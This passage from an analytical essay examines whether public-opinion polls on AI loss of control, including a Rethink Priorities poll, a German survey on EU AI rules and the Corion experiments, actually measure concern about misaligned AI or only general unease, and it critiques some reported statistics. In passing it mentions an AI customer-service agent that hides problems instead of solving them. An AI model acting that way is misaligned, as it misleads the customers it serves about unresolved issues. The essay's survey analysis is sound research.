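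Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll offers a slightly better test, because Elsey and Moss measured three attitudes separately: how much people worried about AI in daily life, whether they expected it to do more harm than good, and how likely they thought extinction from AI was within 50 years. Each predicted support for a pause on some AI research when the other two were held constant, so the extinction question measured something beyond a general dislike of AI. But the link between expecting extinction and supporting a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration wasn't robust. That would roughly fit with people seeing a regulator as a remedy for everyday harms, though Elsey and Moss didn't ask for their reasons.

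The German survey included an explicit statement about control, and the answers predicted opinions on the European Union's AI rules. Of the people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% said the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Cremaschi and colleagues report that this fear explains 87.7% of the variation in opinions about the rules, but their own probabilities don't support such a high figure, since they imply that the fear explains about 9% of the variation in whether people called the rules too lax.

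Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules before the interview, but just 8% answered "don't know" when asked for an opinion of them. Many must have formed a view during the phone call. The rules also ban or restrict particular uses of AI, so wanting them stricter isn't the same as wanting protection from misaligned AI.

The fear hardly predicted whether people wanted any legal requirements for AI. The model implies that about 91% of the most fearful did, compared with about 88% of the least fearful. When nearly everyone supports a measure, no worry can predict that support well. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but even the less popular kinds of regulation scored above the midpoint of the scale. Pollsters would learn more by asking about measures that divide people.

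Finding out whether worry *causes* support would also require experiments. In the Corion experiments, perceived harm correlated with support for bans at between 0.45 and 0.58, but autonomy raised only perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy has no effect on policy preferences, which may be too strong. In the first experiment, perceived harm rose by 0.28 and its correlation with support for bans was 0.51, so we would expect support to rise by about 0.14 (0.28 × 0.51). The measured rise was very close to that, at 0.12, but the experiment was much too small to distinguish it from zero.

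### Is it only unease?

On the most sceptical reading, loss-of-control questions measure little more than general unease about AI. AI Impacts comes close to this view in a review of American polls. It found that people were less concerned with losing control of AI than with misinformation, automation or surveillance, and that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. The review refers to people's "true attitudes (insofar as they exist)". Elsey and Moss similarly say that their question on good and harm may be a catch-all for how good or bad people think AI is.

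The study's own results are the best evidence against the reading that people have only one vague feeling about AI. People's estimates of how likely extinction was helped predict their support for a pause, even after accounting for how much harm they expected. If they had only one vague feeling, the extinction estimates shouldn't have improved the prediction.

Both questions may measure the same unease imprecisely. If so, the second question could improve the prediction without measuring a second attitude, just as two imprecise thermometers give a better estimate of a room's temperature than one. To separate concern about losing control from general unease, researchers would need to ask several questions about each in the same study of policy preferences, and nobody has yet done this.

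### Is it a broad worry about control?

Cremaschi and colleagues interpret the answers more literally. They describe the German item as a measure of anxiety about losing control over AI systems, and consider this anxiety central to how people judge regulation. They don't discuss misalignment, but a broad worry about control would presumably include it.

Saying that worry about control "includes" worry about misalignment doesn't specify how common worry about misalignment is. The statement is true of both invented towns, though the figure is 3.5% in Town A and 31.5% in Town B. Citing the 60% as concern about misalignment would greatly overstate that concern in Town A and nearly double it in Town B.

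The broad measure is still useful despite this objection. If a minister wants to know whether voters are uneasy about who or what controls AI, 60% is a fair answer in both towns. The figure is misleading only when somebody treats it as a measure of a narrower concern, and a follow-up question to a few hundred of the respondents would show how many of them have that concern.

### Is lay worry close enough?

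People who campaign on AI safety tend to care less about the distinction. Voters can want AI that does as it's told without knowing how training can go wrong. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that 27% trust an AI's creators to keep control, and says this "translates to" public support for regulation and slowdowns. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser reports that voters have recently become willing to discuss existential risk from AI, and recommends talking about it more when campaigning for politicians such as Alex Bores. Voters can be willing to discuss a risk without being worried about it, but their willingness may be enough for a campaigner.

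The argument works well for some respondents. The customer whose complaint vanished wants an agent that solves problems instead of hiding them, as does an alignment researcher.

But many people fear what others will do with AI that obeys them. The software that clones a daughter's voice, for example, does what the gang tells it to. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* considered the most pressing risk to be "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI, and a more obedient AI would help such a corporation. In Town A, misuse and concentrated power contribute 24 of the 60 points, so two in five of the people who agree are worried about the people who control AI.

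A campaigner can answer that some measures would help with both problems. An inspector who can shut down AI systems could stop a misaligned system or an obedient one that a company is abusing. Someone who wants "somebody to be able to stop it" would have good reason to support such an inspector, whichever danger they have in mind. But if they distrust the developer, they might see no point in paying for research that makes AI follow the developer's wishes more closely. A pollster who wants to know whether the public supports either measure should therefore ask about that measure.
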